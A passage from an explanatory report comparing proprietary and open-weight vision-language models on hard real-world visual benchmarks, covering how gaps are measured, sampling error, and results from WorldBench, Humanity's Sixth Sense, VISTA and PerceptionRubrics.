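# Accuracy gaps between proprietary and open-weight vision-language models on hard, real-world visual questions

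## What is being compared, and how is the gap measured?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can show it a photograph of a bus timetable and ask when the last bus leaves. Proprietary models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run only on their developer's servers, and customers use them through an app or a paid programming interface (an API). Developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, publish the trained model for anyone to download and run. The accuracy gap between the two groups matters to, for example, a hospital that may not send its records to an outside company and wants to know how much accuracy it gives up by running a model on its own machines. The size of the gap depends on which models are included in each group and how the difference is calculated.

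### From image to answer

Most current models join two neural networks, a vision encoder that processes the picture and a much larger language model that writes the answer. The size difference is fairly extreme in Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NVIDIA's catalogue entry, *Kimi-K2.6*, lists 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for the encoder and 1 trillion for the language model.

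In a typical design, the software resizes the picture and cuts it into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. The encoder converts the patches into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent what each patch contains and how it relates to the rest of the picture. A small connecting layer then converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The software also splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The language model processes the picture and question as one sequence and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much they write.

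The model card for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, includes a few lines of sample code for answering a question about an image. The code loads a photograph of some sweets and the question "What animal is on the candy?", turns both into model inputs, lets the model generate at most 40 tokens, and converts those back into text.

Errors can enter at any point. Suppose a photograph of a receipt is 4,000 pixels wide and the software shrinks it to 1,120. Print that stood 20 pixels tall now stands less than 6, and no amount of reasoning afterwards will reliably recover a digit that the resizing has smeared. (Developers of proprietary models publish little about their encoders, so it is an inference that their models work in broadly the same way.)

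The candy question is an easy one. Harder questions about the same kind of everyday material might run like this:

- A photograph shows three parking notices stacked on one pole. May a car without a permit stand here at 5 p.m. on a Tuesday?
- Someone has crossed out a line on a scanned invoice and written in a new quantity by hand. What does the customer now owe?
- A screenshot shows an airline's booking page. Which is the cheapest fare that includes a checked bag and lands before noon?

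Real-world visual questions also include questions about charts and about scenes where the answer depends on which object is behind another. These are all questions that somebody might need answered. Synthetic puzzles, such as mazes, overlapping circles to count, and grids of computer-drawn shapes with one missing, are a separate category. They isolate a single skill, and a researcher can generate thousands of them, but a model that fails at mazes may still read invoices well. Some cases fall between the two categories, such as a bar chart that a researcher has drawn from made-up numbers. "Hard" means hard for models, so a question that any ten-year-old could answer qualifies if good models keep getting it wrong.

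### Open-weight and proprietary models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. A proprietary model is available only through its developer's service, regardless of the developer's country. Many papers call open-weight models "open-source," although most developers release less than that term implies, often withholding the training data and training code.

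A developer's name does not always show whether a model is proprietary or open-weight. Alibaba, for example, sells closed Qwen models alongside its open ones, so a visual test score reported only for "Qwen" could belong to either side of the comparison. 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article from a Chinese financial news site, traces the two lines back to 2024, when Alibaba's Qwen team was already distinguishing its large open model from a larger closed one, and says the team later offered the "Max" models only through its own chat service and API. In the current generation, Qwen4-Max, which reads text, images and video, came out on 16 November 2026 with its weights closed. Less than three weeks later, Alibaba released the weights of the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B, which takes the same kinds of input according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input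 and million-token context* (2026).

Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the new model with earlier Qwen flagships whose weights were open. In the Max line, only one earlier release fits that description, and its open version cannot answer questions about images. Alibaba published the weights of that model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, in August 2026. Qwen's model card describes it as text-only and lists vision input among the extra features of Qwen3.8-Max, the version that Alibaba hosts.

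Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's flagship, is hard to classify because Moonshot launched it on 23 October 2026, before releasing its weights. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that the model was then available only through Moonshot's applications and API, and that the company had promised the weights for 4 November. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, therefore labelled it "Proprietary model" in October on its page *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The launch post from Kimi, Moonshot's product brand, already called it an "open-weight model". By 5 November the weights were on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed. Moonshot had done much the same in July with the previous model, Kimi K3, for which Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) ran a public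 countdown to the weights' release.

In the last week of October, a tester could have reasonably classified K3.1 Pro as either proprietary or open-weight. The choice mattered because the model had just placed fourth on Artificial Analysis' general index with 55 points, 11 more than Kimi K3. However, that index mostly covers coding, science and office work, and K3.1 Pro's visual scores vary with the test settings. For visual questions, the workable rule is to count a model as open-weight if, on the day of the test, anyone could download weights that accept images. This rule sorts the unclear cases as follows.

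| Model | Takes images | Weights downloadable | Class for visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (August 2026) | no | yes | neither |
| Qwen3.8-Max, the hosted version | yes | no | proprietary |
| Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | yes | no | proprietary |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B (December 2026) | yes | yes | open-weight |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026 | yes | no | proprietary |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro from early November 2026 | yes | yes | open-weight |

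Models with downloadable weights can still carry restrictions. Qwen4-35B-A3B comes under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows modification and commercial use. Moonshot's licence for its earlier Kimi K2, quoted by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, added the condition that a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name prominently. Artificial Analysis marks such models as open weights with commercial use restricted, and has a separate label for licences that forbid commercial use altogether. Hardware also limits who can run a model. The Kimi K3 weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so running it requires a rack of expensive chips. Licence terms and hardware requirements don't change a model's accuracy, but they do affect whether a small gap between the best proprietary and open-weight models is useful to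 a particular buyer.

### Ways to state a gap

On a hypothetical test that allows one try per question, a proprietary model answers 64% of the questions correctly and an open-weight model 57%, a gap of 7 percentage points. The same two models could show a different gap if the test gave credit for at least one success in several tries (pass@k) or required success on all of them (pass^k).

The simplest measure is the difference in percentage points. For scores of 64% and 57%, the gap is 7 points, which means seven more correct answers per hundred questions. But the significance of a gap depends on how high the scores are. At 98% and 96%, the gap is only 2 points, yet the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes.

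The ratio of error rates captures that. The open-weight model in the example is wrong on 43% of questions and the proprietary one on 36%, and 43 / 36 = 1.19, so the open-weight model makes about 19% more errors. This is often the more useful figure for someone who has to check and correct a model's output. The ratio is much less informative when both models score very low. A model that scores 12% answers 50% more questions correctly than one that scores 8%, but the error ratio is only 1.05. When scores are close to 100%, the ratio becomes less reliable because a few mistakes in the answer key can account for many of the remaining errors.

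Multiple-choice scores should be corrected for guessing, since a model that guesses at random among four options will get about 25% right. The corrected score is (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 when every answer is right. If the invented test had four options per question, 64% would become 52% and 57% would become about 43%, so the gap would grow from 7 points to a little over 9. For free-form questions, chance is close to zero, so the correction has almost no effect. This is one reason why a 7-point gap on a multiple-choice test is not equivalent to a 7-point gap on an open-ended one.

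The gap can also be measured as a lag, the time between a proprietary model first reaching a score and an open-weight model first reaching it. If a proprietary model first reached 64% in March and an open-weight model first did so in September, the lag is six months. This measure is useful to a buyer who is deciding whether to wait, and it can be compared across tests with quite different scales. But it requires running the same test in the same way over a long period, and until an open-weight model reaches the score, only a minimum lag can be given. The dating problem described above also affects it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch and the release of its weights were just under two weeks apart, a difference that hardly matters for a lag of a year but is noticeable for a lag of three months.

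Whatever the unit, the gap also depends on which models are compared. Suppose three proprietary models score 64%, 60% and 50%, and four open-weight models score 57%, 41%, 34% and 28%. The gap between the best models is 7 points, while the gap between the averages is 58 − 40 = 18 points. Both figures are correct, but the first compares the strongest available model of each kind, while the second depends on every model the testers chose to include. It is easy to shift the average gap by accident. Leaving out the weakest open-weight model, perhaps a tiny one built for phones, reduces it to 14 points even though no model has changed. Papers often test many small open-weight models beside a few proprietary flagships, so there is reason to be wary of their averages.

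Comparing the best model from each group is also flawed, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. If five models each had a true accuracy of 64%, and each answered its own random sample of 200 questions, the top score would be about 68% on average. The effect is smaller when all five answer the same questions, because they share some of the luck, but the group with more entrants still has a slight advantage.

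A same-size comparison tries to separate the effect of being proprietary from the effect of being big. It is mostly feasible among open-weight models, because many proprietary developers do not disclose parameter counts. Artificial Analysis groups open-weight models by size, with boundaries at 4, 40 and 150 billion parameters, and compares each only with others in its class. It groups proprietary models by price instead. Price is a poor proxy for size because it also reflects the developer's margin and any discount the market has forced. Size itself is ambiguous for the many new models that are mixtures of experts, which run only part of the network for each token. Qwen4-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. Artificial Analysis' classes would make it "small" by total parameters but "tiny" by active parameters.

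### Sampling error

The questions in a test are a sample of all those that someone might have asked. Another sample would have given somewhat different scores, and the 7 points in the example could be partly or wholly luck. The standard error measures how much a result would typically move from sample to sample. For a single accuracy p on n questions it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two models, if one treats their samples as independent, the two variances add:

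√(0.64 × 0.36/n + 0.57 × 0.43/n) = √(0.4755/n)

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the conventional 95% margin. With 2,000 questions the margin is 3.0 points, so the gap is 7 ± 3 and the whole interval is above zero. With 200 questions the margin is 9.6 points and the interval runs from about −3 to +17, so the open-weight model could still be the better one. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many.

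Two models are nearly always tested on the same questions, so it is wrong to treat their results as independent samples. Some questions are hard for every model. If the set happens to contain many blurred photographs, both scores fall together and the difference between them barely changes. A paired test accounts for this by using the difference on each question. Suppose both models are right on 100 of the 200 questions, only the proprietary model on 28, only the open-weight model on 14, and neither on 58. The totals are still 64% and 57%. The per-question difference is +1 in 28 cases, −1 in 14 and 0 in the other 158, with a standard deviation of 0.453. Dividing by √200 and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 6.3 points instead of 9.6, which the 7-point gap slightly exceeds.

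The gain from pairing depends on how strongly the two models' scores are correlated across questions. If they were uncorrelated, the paired formula would give the same 9.6 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) argues that correlation is likely even between unrelated models, which makes the smaller error "free", and recommends that developers publish paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends pairing as a general practice. The same logic applies to comparisons other than those between models. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how these models read values off bar charts, compares different regions within the same pair of images, so that variation between charts cancels out.

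Pairing requires the result for every question, and many papers report only the totals. A reader with only the totals can compute the independent margin and treat it as cautious, because it will usually be too wide.

The margin can also be too narrow when several questions share a source. A model that misreads an invoice's layout may miss all five questions about it, so those questions are not independent evidence. Suppose the 200 questions in the example concern 40 documents, five to each, and the per-question differences within a document correlate at 0.2. The variance then rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, the paired margin grows from 6.3 to 8.4 points, and the interval around the gap now includes zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a version of the standard error for grouped questions, which tests built on documents or on several questions per photograph should use.

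Ranking many models also raises the chance of finding false differences. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and if all twenty were equally good, a 5% threshold would still flag nine or ten of those pairs as different. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) says that comparing more than two models robustly is statistically challenging, and warns that leaderboards without error margins encourage readers to take every difference as real. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares several models on one set of questions using a mixed model, a regression that includes a separate term for each group of related questions. Its estimate agrees with the two-model formula when the questions are about equally redundant in every group. When some groups are much more redundant than others, the two estimates can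 differ, and the paper suggests comparing them on held-out data.

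## How large is the gap on varied images of the everyday world?

On WorldBench, a test of 2,000 questions about 2,000 very different pictures, the best proprietary model tested leads the best open-weight model by 7.4 percentage points. In results from June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 64.0% of the questions correctly and Qwen3.5-VL-27B answered 56.6%. Other broad tests show wider gaps. The widest is 27 to 29 points, on a test that includes proprietary models newer than any in WorldBench.

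### How WorldBench works

*WorldBench* (Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier tests cover many kinds of task but too few kinds of picture. The categories used in older image collections are mostly physical things. For example, more than 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds, and none are web pages, screenshots or games.

The researchers therefore began with a list of what pictures can show. They chose seven broad domains, used a language model to propose subdomains for most of them, pruned the redundant ones, and repeated this until no major new subdomain appeared. The language model then expanded each subdomain into specific concepts. The final 2,000 concepts range from crabs and comedy shows to shopping-cart pages, supply-and-demand curves and installing an app. For nearly every concept, the researchers picked one picture from a few hundred search-engine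 results, favouring busy scenes over neat close-ups. They took the robotics pictures from an existing dataset instead, because the web has few pictures from a robot's point of view.

Annotators then wrote one four-option question per picture, such as what colour of hat most people are wearing, which way the longest scratch on a pair of Crocs runs, or which side the light is coming from. They revised each question until at least one leading model got it wrong, which may have lowered the scores of the models used to test the questions. Volunteers from outside the team audited a sample of 100 questions, and the researchers turned the faults the volunteers found into rules for reviewing the whole set.

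The pictures in WorldBench seem unusually varied. Twelve volunteers made 360 side-by-side comparisons, and their votes ranked it as more varied than eight other tests. But the extra variety changes the results less than one might expect. Among the open-weight models that the researchers ran on their own machines, accuracy on WorldBench had an average correlation of 0.94 with accuracy on three older tests. Yin and colleagues take this as a sign that WorldBench measures something different, because the other tests correlate even more strongly with one another. Still, with a correlation of 0.94, a model that does well on the older tests will usually do well on WorldBench.

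### Fifteen results and several possible gaps

Every model received the same prompt, which asked for a brief explanation and then a letter. The 15 entries cover 13 models because GPT-5.4 appears at two levels of reasoning effort, and Alibaba's hosted Qwen3.5-VL-Plus appears with reasoning ("Thinking") and without it ("Instruct").

| Entry | Class | Accuracy (%) | Difference from Qwen3.5-VL-27B (points) |
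|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | proprietary | 64.0 | +7.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | proprietary | 61.8 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-Plus, Thinking | proprietary | 59.3 | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | proprietary | 58.2 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-27B | open-weight | 56.6 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | proprietary | 53.7 | −2.9 |
| Grok 4.2 | proprietary | 53.3 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.4, low effort | proprietary | 53.0 | −3.6 |
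| Qwen3.5-VL-35B-A3B | open-weight | 52.9 | −3.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open-weight | 52.5 | −4.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | open-weight | 49.7 | −6.9 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-Plus, Instruct | proprietary | 48.7 | −7.9 |
| GLM-4.6V | open-weight | 42.5 | −14.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | open-weight | 41.2 | −15.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | open-weight | 34.6 | −22.0 |

Sampling error is unlikely to explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's 7.4-point lead. With 2,000 questions, the 95% margin of error is ±3.0 points, which is cautious because it ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. The open-weight model makes 21% more errors than Gemini. After correction for guessing, Gemini scores 52.0% and the open-weight model 42.1%, which widens the gap to 9.9 points.

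The gap is much smaller or reversed for other companies' flagships, though. GPT-5.4 at high effort leads Qwen3.5-VL-27B by only 1.6 points, within a margin of 3.1. Claude Opus 4.7 trails the Qwen model by 2.9 points, just inside the margin, and Grok 4.2 trails it by 3.3, just outside. On this evidence, choosing Claude over the free Qwen model in June 2026 would not have improved accuracy on questions like these.

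The clear proprietary lead on WorldBench comes mostly from Google's two Gemini models. Without them, the best proprietary entry would be Alibaba's hosted model, which is 2.7 points ahead of Alibaba's open-weight model. The gap between Google's own models is much larger, with Gemma 4 31B, its best open-weight entry, 14.3 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The eight proprietary entries average 56.5% and the seven open-weight entries average 47.1%, a gap of 9.4 points. Excluding the smallest model, Gemma 4 E4B, narrows the gap to 7.3 points. The best open-weight model scores about the same as the proprietary average.

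Size explains little of the ranking among the open-weight models. Qwen3.5-VL-27B, with 27 billion parameters, beats GLM-4.6V (106 billion), InternVL3.5 (241 billion) and Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion). However, WorldBench may have left out the strongest open-weight model. *Lost in Reality* (2026), a study of how well models handle figures in real-world photographs, also covers an open-weight Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, which WorldBench omits. If that model is better than the 27-billion-parameter one on everyday pictures, the true gap in June was smaller than 7.4 points.

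### Where the gap is widest

The seven domains differ a great deal. In the table below, the third and fourth columns show how the two overall leaders did in each domain. The last column instead uses the best proprietary and best open-weight models for each domain.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | Qwen3.5-VL-27B (%) | Gap between these two (points) | Best-against-best gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
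| Documents, charts and tables | 73.8 | 57.6 | 16.2 | 14.5 |
| Digital world | 71.4 | 58.5 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Living things | 62.0 | 50.6 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Scenes | 61.4 | 53.3 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Objects | 60.7 | 57.5 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Agents (robots, games, web tasks) | 62.0 | 60.2 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Academics | 64.0 | 61.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The gap is widest on documents, charts and tables, whether the comparison is between the best proprietary and open-weight models in each domain or between the overall leaders of each type. Comparing the best models in each domain, the gap is narrowest in academics, which includes material such as technical drawings and economics diagrams. Between the two overall leaders, the gap is even narrower in the agents domain.

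These figures are much less certain than the overall gap because each domain has far fewer questions. Each score is based on a whole number of correct answers, and the published percentages fit about 172 questions on documents and 228 on academics, which gives conservative margins of error of about 10 and 9 points. The 16.2-point gap on documents is therefore too large to be explained by sampling error, but the 2.2-point gap on academics could easily be zero or several points in either direction. The widest and narrowest of seven noisy gaps also tend to look more extreme than they are.

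Google's models again account for much of the pattern. Without them, the gap on documents between the best proprietary model and the best open-weight model would fall from 14.5 to 5.2 points. The widest gap would be in the digital world, where GPT-5.4 leads by 8.8 points, and in academics the open-weight Qwen3.5-VL-27B would lead by 1.7.

WorldBench does not measure how much accuracy models lose when they see a photograph of a chart instead of the clean chart, as they often do in practice. *Lost in Reality* measured this by comparing accuracy on clean figures with accuracy on real-world images of figures, including ones on paper and in book pages. All 23 open-weight models lost between 7.6 and 15.0 points, and the newest, Qwen3.8-27B, lost 12.1. The three strongest proprietary models lost only 1.6 to 4.4, so their lead over an open-weight model on clean figures would grow by about 3 to 13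 points, depending on the pair. However, GPT-6 Luna, which is also proprietary, lost 14.6. Image orientation explains part of the loss. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open-weight model, lost 21.8 points on images stored sideways or upside down and 7.3 on upright ones. Users could rotate the images first, but every open-weight model still lost at least 4.6 points on upright images.

### Humanity's Sixth Sense

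A test from October 2026 covers newer proprietary and open-weight models and shows a far wider gap. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models about things a scene implies but doesn't directly show. Of the 522 tasks, 288 use a still image and 234 use a video clip. The researchers work mainly at Scale AI, which produces data and tests for AI developers, and Elorian, an AI company.

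Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows several of the questions. One is whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf. They would, in the gaps already there. Another is which way the wind is blowing in an image of a striped flag. It is blowing towards the camera, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered "from right to left" on each of three attempts.

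Of 3,466 questions, 522 passed three rounds of review, which required the reviewers to agree unanimously on the answer. Models answer in their own words, and Claude Opus 5, acting as judge, marks an answer wrong if it misses any of the required points. This is stricter than WorldBench's multiple choice and leaves little room for lucky guesses. When the researchers removed the pictures and videos, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%. The choice of judge seems to matter little, since two judges from other companies ranked a sample of five models in the same order.

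In *Mandela-Bench* (2026), twenty people who answered the questions under the same conditions got 93.1% right. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% (±4.1 points). The best model that is certainly open-weight, GLM-5.3-Flash from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored half that, 26.8% (±3.0), followed by Kimi K3 at 25.5%. Both are downloadable, and *Mandela-Bench* ran them locally. The gap between the best proprietary model and the best model that is certainly open-weight is therefore 26.8 points, give or take about 5.

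This figure depends on how two Qwen models are classified. Qwen3.8-Max scored 33.0%, but it counts as proprietary because the version that Qwen released is text-only. "Qwen3.8-flash" scored 30.9%, and the gap is 22.7 points if this is the downloadable Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which is unclear.

GPT-6 Astra leads GLM-5.3-Flash by 25.4 points on still images and 28.5 on video, so video accounts for only a little of the gap. The lead also varies much less across subjects than Gemini's did on WorldBench. It ranges from 24.6 points on patterns and unstated consequences to 27.9 on social situations, where nearly all the models did worst.

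The choice of proprietary model affects the gap even more on Humanity's Sixth Sense than on WorldBench. GLM-5.3-Flash scored higher than six of the proprietary entries. Its 5.8-point lead over GPT-6 Luna (21.0%) exceeds the margin of error of about 4 points, but its 3.3-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8 (23.5%) does not. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that Kimi K3 had come close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular tests in July. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, it trailed them by 9.0 and 4.5 points, similar to the WorldBench gap, but it trailed the newer GPT-6 Astra by 28.1 points. Most of the increase in the gap therefore comes from the latest proprietary models, and the test's format or subject matter cannot fully explain it.

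The set of open-weight models is also incomplete. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* describes the successor to the Qwen model that led the open-weight group on WorldBench. Guo and colleagues did not list a score for this successor, so the best open-weight result in their table may not be the best that was available.

Proprietary models have since moved slightly further ahead. Scale Labs, Scale AI's site for test results, later listed Gemini 4 Argon first with 55.4%. That would widen the gap with GLM-5.3-Flash to 28.6 points, though Gemini's lead over GPT-6 Astra is well within the margin of error.

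### The range across broad tests

Two other rankings fall between these results. In *Vision Evals* (2026), Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools, averages scores for five tasks on real-world images: locating objects, counting, identification, reading text and reasoning. On 10 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 89.4%, and the best open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, had 69.5%. The 19.9-point gap is approximate because the Qwen average covers only four of the five tasks. The averages also depend on the mix of tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 84.4% for identification but only 33.1% for locating objects, which is fairly different from ordinary question answering (Roboflow, 2026).

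Scale Labs' *VISTA* has 758 questions about photographs and graphics, such as how many more ears of corn a cook should put on the grill to feed six people. A March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 54.7%. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, scored 41.9%, which is 12.8 points lower. Kimi's score was unusually unstable, varying by about 4 points over three runs.

VISTA also provides a rough check on WorldBench, because GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 were tested on both. At its highest listed effort on each, GPT-5.4 led Kimi K2.5 by 9.0 points on VISTA and 5.7 on WorldBench. Correcting for guessing raises the WorldBench lead to 7.6 points, so the gaps for this pair are fairly similar. VISTA's wider gap between the best proprietary and best open-weight models seems to be due in good part to the absence of Qwen3.5-VL-27B.

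| Test | Date | Best proprietary | Best open-weight | Gap (points) | Open-weight errors per proprietary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldBench | June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 64.0% | Qwen3.5-VL-27B, 56.6% | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| VISTA | models up to March 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54.7% | Kimi K2.5, 41.9% | 12.8 | 1.3 |
| Vision Evals | November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 89.4% | Qwen3.8-27B, 69.5% | about 20 | 2.9 |
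| Humanity's Sixth Sense | October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 53.6% | GLM-5.3-Flash, 26.8% | 26.8 | 1.6 |

On broad tests, the gap between the best proprietary and best open-weight models ranges from about 7 to 27 points, or nearly 29 with Gemini 4 Argon. The order of the tests changes if the gap is measured by relative error. On Vision Evals, the open-weight model makes almost three times as many errors as the leader, a bigger relative difference than on Humanity's Sixth Sense, where even the best model is wrong nearly half the time.

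The gap can fall below this range on narrower tests. On *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), a test with questions about videos filmed in conditions such as fog and snow, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.8% and Kimi K3 85.4%. The gap is only 2.4 points, but because both scores are high, Kimi K3 makes about 20% more errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, much as the open-weight leader does on WorldBench.

WorldBench and VISTA predate the proprietary models GPT-6 and Gemini 4 and the open-weight models Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash, whose weights TechNode reported were available through Hugging Face. Humanity's Sixth Sense, published in October, includes GPT-6 Astra but predates Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-35B-A3B. The November Vision Evals figures are from before Qwen4-35B-A3B was released and before Gemini 4 Neon took first place with 91.0% later that month. The 27-point gap is therefore between a recent proprietary flagship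 and open-weight models that already have successors, and it may overstate the gap in December.

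## Does the gap lie in seeing, knowing or reasoning?

Answering a question about a picture can require three abilities. Suppose a traveller photographs a statue in front of a church and asks whether the person depicted lived to see the church finished. A model has to make out the details of the statue and the church (seeing), recall who the person was, when they died and when the church was finished (knowing), and compare the dates (reasoning). Researchers can't tell from a wrong answer alone which step failed, so they have built tests that each focus mainly on one ability.

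In three of these tests, all from 2026, the best proprietary model led the best open-weight model by 8.5 points for seeing, 1.1 for knowing and 20.8 for reasoning. These gaps are hard to compare because the tests cover different generations of open-weight models. Comparing the same two models, one proprietary and one open-weight, across all three tests gives gaps of about 27 points for seeing, 24 for knowing and 21 for reasoning, which makes reasoning the smallest gap instead of the largest.

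### Seeing: how PerceptionRubrics works

*PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models see by having them describe crowded images and checking each description against a list of facts. The team presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Most of them work at StepFun, a Chinese company that makes open-weight models.

The images come from existing public test sets and include photographs, documents, app and web screenshots, charts, scientific diagrams, puzzles and artworks. StepFun's Step3-VL-10B model rated each candidate from 1 to 10 for visual complexity and for information content, and the researchers kept those that scored above the threshold for their category.

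Three proprietary models then wrote the reference captions: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and ByteDance's Seed-1.8. Each model described the image independently. For at most two rounds, the models compared the descriptions with the image, ranked them and rewrote them into a better version. The researchers discarded the image unless all three models chose the same caption as the best. Human annotators checked the remaining captions. This left 1,038 images, with captions averaging 770 words.

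Gemini 3 Pro turned each caption into two kinds of true-or-false checks. "Must-right" checks cover essential facts, such as the title of a settings page in a screenshot. "Easy-wrong" checks cover details that models tend to miss or invent. To write the easy-wrong checks, Gemini compared the reference caption with descriptions from a pool of other models and looked for common mistakes. For a photograph of a vegetable display, one check requires the description to say that the vegetable in the bottom-left corner is broccoli. The instructions for easy-wrong checks exclude gaps in knowledge, so a model that describes a game character as a girl with blonde hair is not penalized for leaving out her name. The average image has about four must-right checks and six easy-wrong ones.

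A judge model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, reads each description without seeing the image and marks every check as passed (1) or failed (0). The score for an image with j must-right checks (m) and k easy-wrong checks (e) is

S = G × (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / k, where G = m₁ × m₂ × … × mⱼ

If a description fails any must-right check, G is 0 and so is the score. For example, a description that passes all four must-right checks and five of six easy-wrong checks scores 83%, but one that passes only three must-right checks scores 0, even if it passes all six easy-wrong checks. The rule is this strict because one wrong digit in a financial table can make the whole description useless but would barely lower an ordinary average.

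### Where open-weight models see less

Seed-2.0-Lite, a proprietary ByteDance model, scored highest of the 25 models, at 70.07%. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, scored 61.61%. The gap is 8.5 points, with a 95% margin of error of at most about 4 points.

As on WorldBench, the gap depends on a few models. Only five of the 14 proprietary entries beat Qwen3.5: Seed-2.0-Lite, three Gemini models, and Alibaba's own Qwen3.6-Plus, which is ahead by 0.7 points. GPT-5.4 scored 60.8%, GPT-5.5 scored 55.2%, and a May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 12.6%. The second-best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 51.8%, so without Qwen3.5 the gap would be 18.3 points.

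| Type of image | Seed-2.0-Lite (%) | Qwen3.5-397B (%) | Gap between these two (points) | Best-against-best gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks and cultural objects | 72.6 | 56.9 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Documents | 73.6 | 60.2 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Natural scenes | 79.2 | 68.5 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Charts and tables | 72.6 | 64.0 | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| App and web screenshots | 59.1 | 54.8 | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| Scientific and expert images | 80.9 | 77.6 | 3.3 | 8.5 |
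| Logic and puzzles | 61.5 | 58.3 | 3.2 | 6.0 |

WorldBench also had its widest gap on documents, charts and tables, so that weakness shows up in two tests with quite different designs. The wide gap on artworks and cultural objects is harder to interpret. The checks are supposed to ignore missing names, but recognising an artefact probably also helps a model pick out the relevant details.

Qwen3.5 rarely misses the main content of an image. It passes 93.6% of individual must-right checks, against 95.6% for Seed-2.0-Lite. The gate magnifies this small difference, and Qwen3.5 passes it on 78.9% of images, against 82.9% for Seed-2.0-Lite. On the images where each model passes the gate, Qwen3.5 passes an average of 78.1% of the easy-wrong checks and Seed-2.0-Lite 84.6%. Roughly 5 points of the 8.5-point gap therefore come from fine details and 3 from essential facts.

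Describing an image is also a different task from answering a question about it. A description fails a check if it omits the relevant fact, even if the model could have reported that fact when asked. This may explain why GPT-5.5 did worse than the older GPT-5.4. The two pass almost the same share of must-right checks (93.2% and 93.6%), but GPT-5.5 passes fewer easy-wrong checks (69.3% against 74.9%), as one would expect if its descriptions were shorter.

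Wei and colleagues found no significant correlation between description length and score for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a weak one, 0.17, for Kimi K2.6. Each correlation compares descriptions by the same model, so it does not rule out an advantage for models that generally write more.

### Could the test favour proprietary models?

Wei and colleagues conclude that open-weight models often rival proprietary ones in reasoning but still trail in perception. They call the perception gap "persistent", although a single round of testing cannot show whether a gap persists. The size of the gap is also questionable, because they relied so heavily on proprietary models to build the test.

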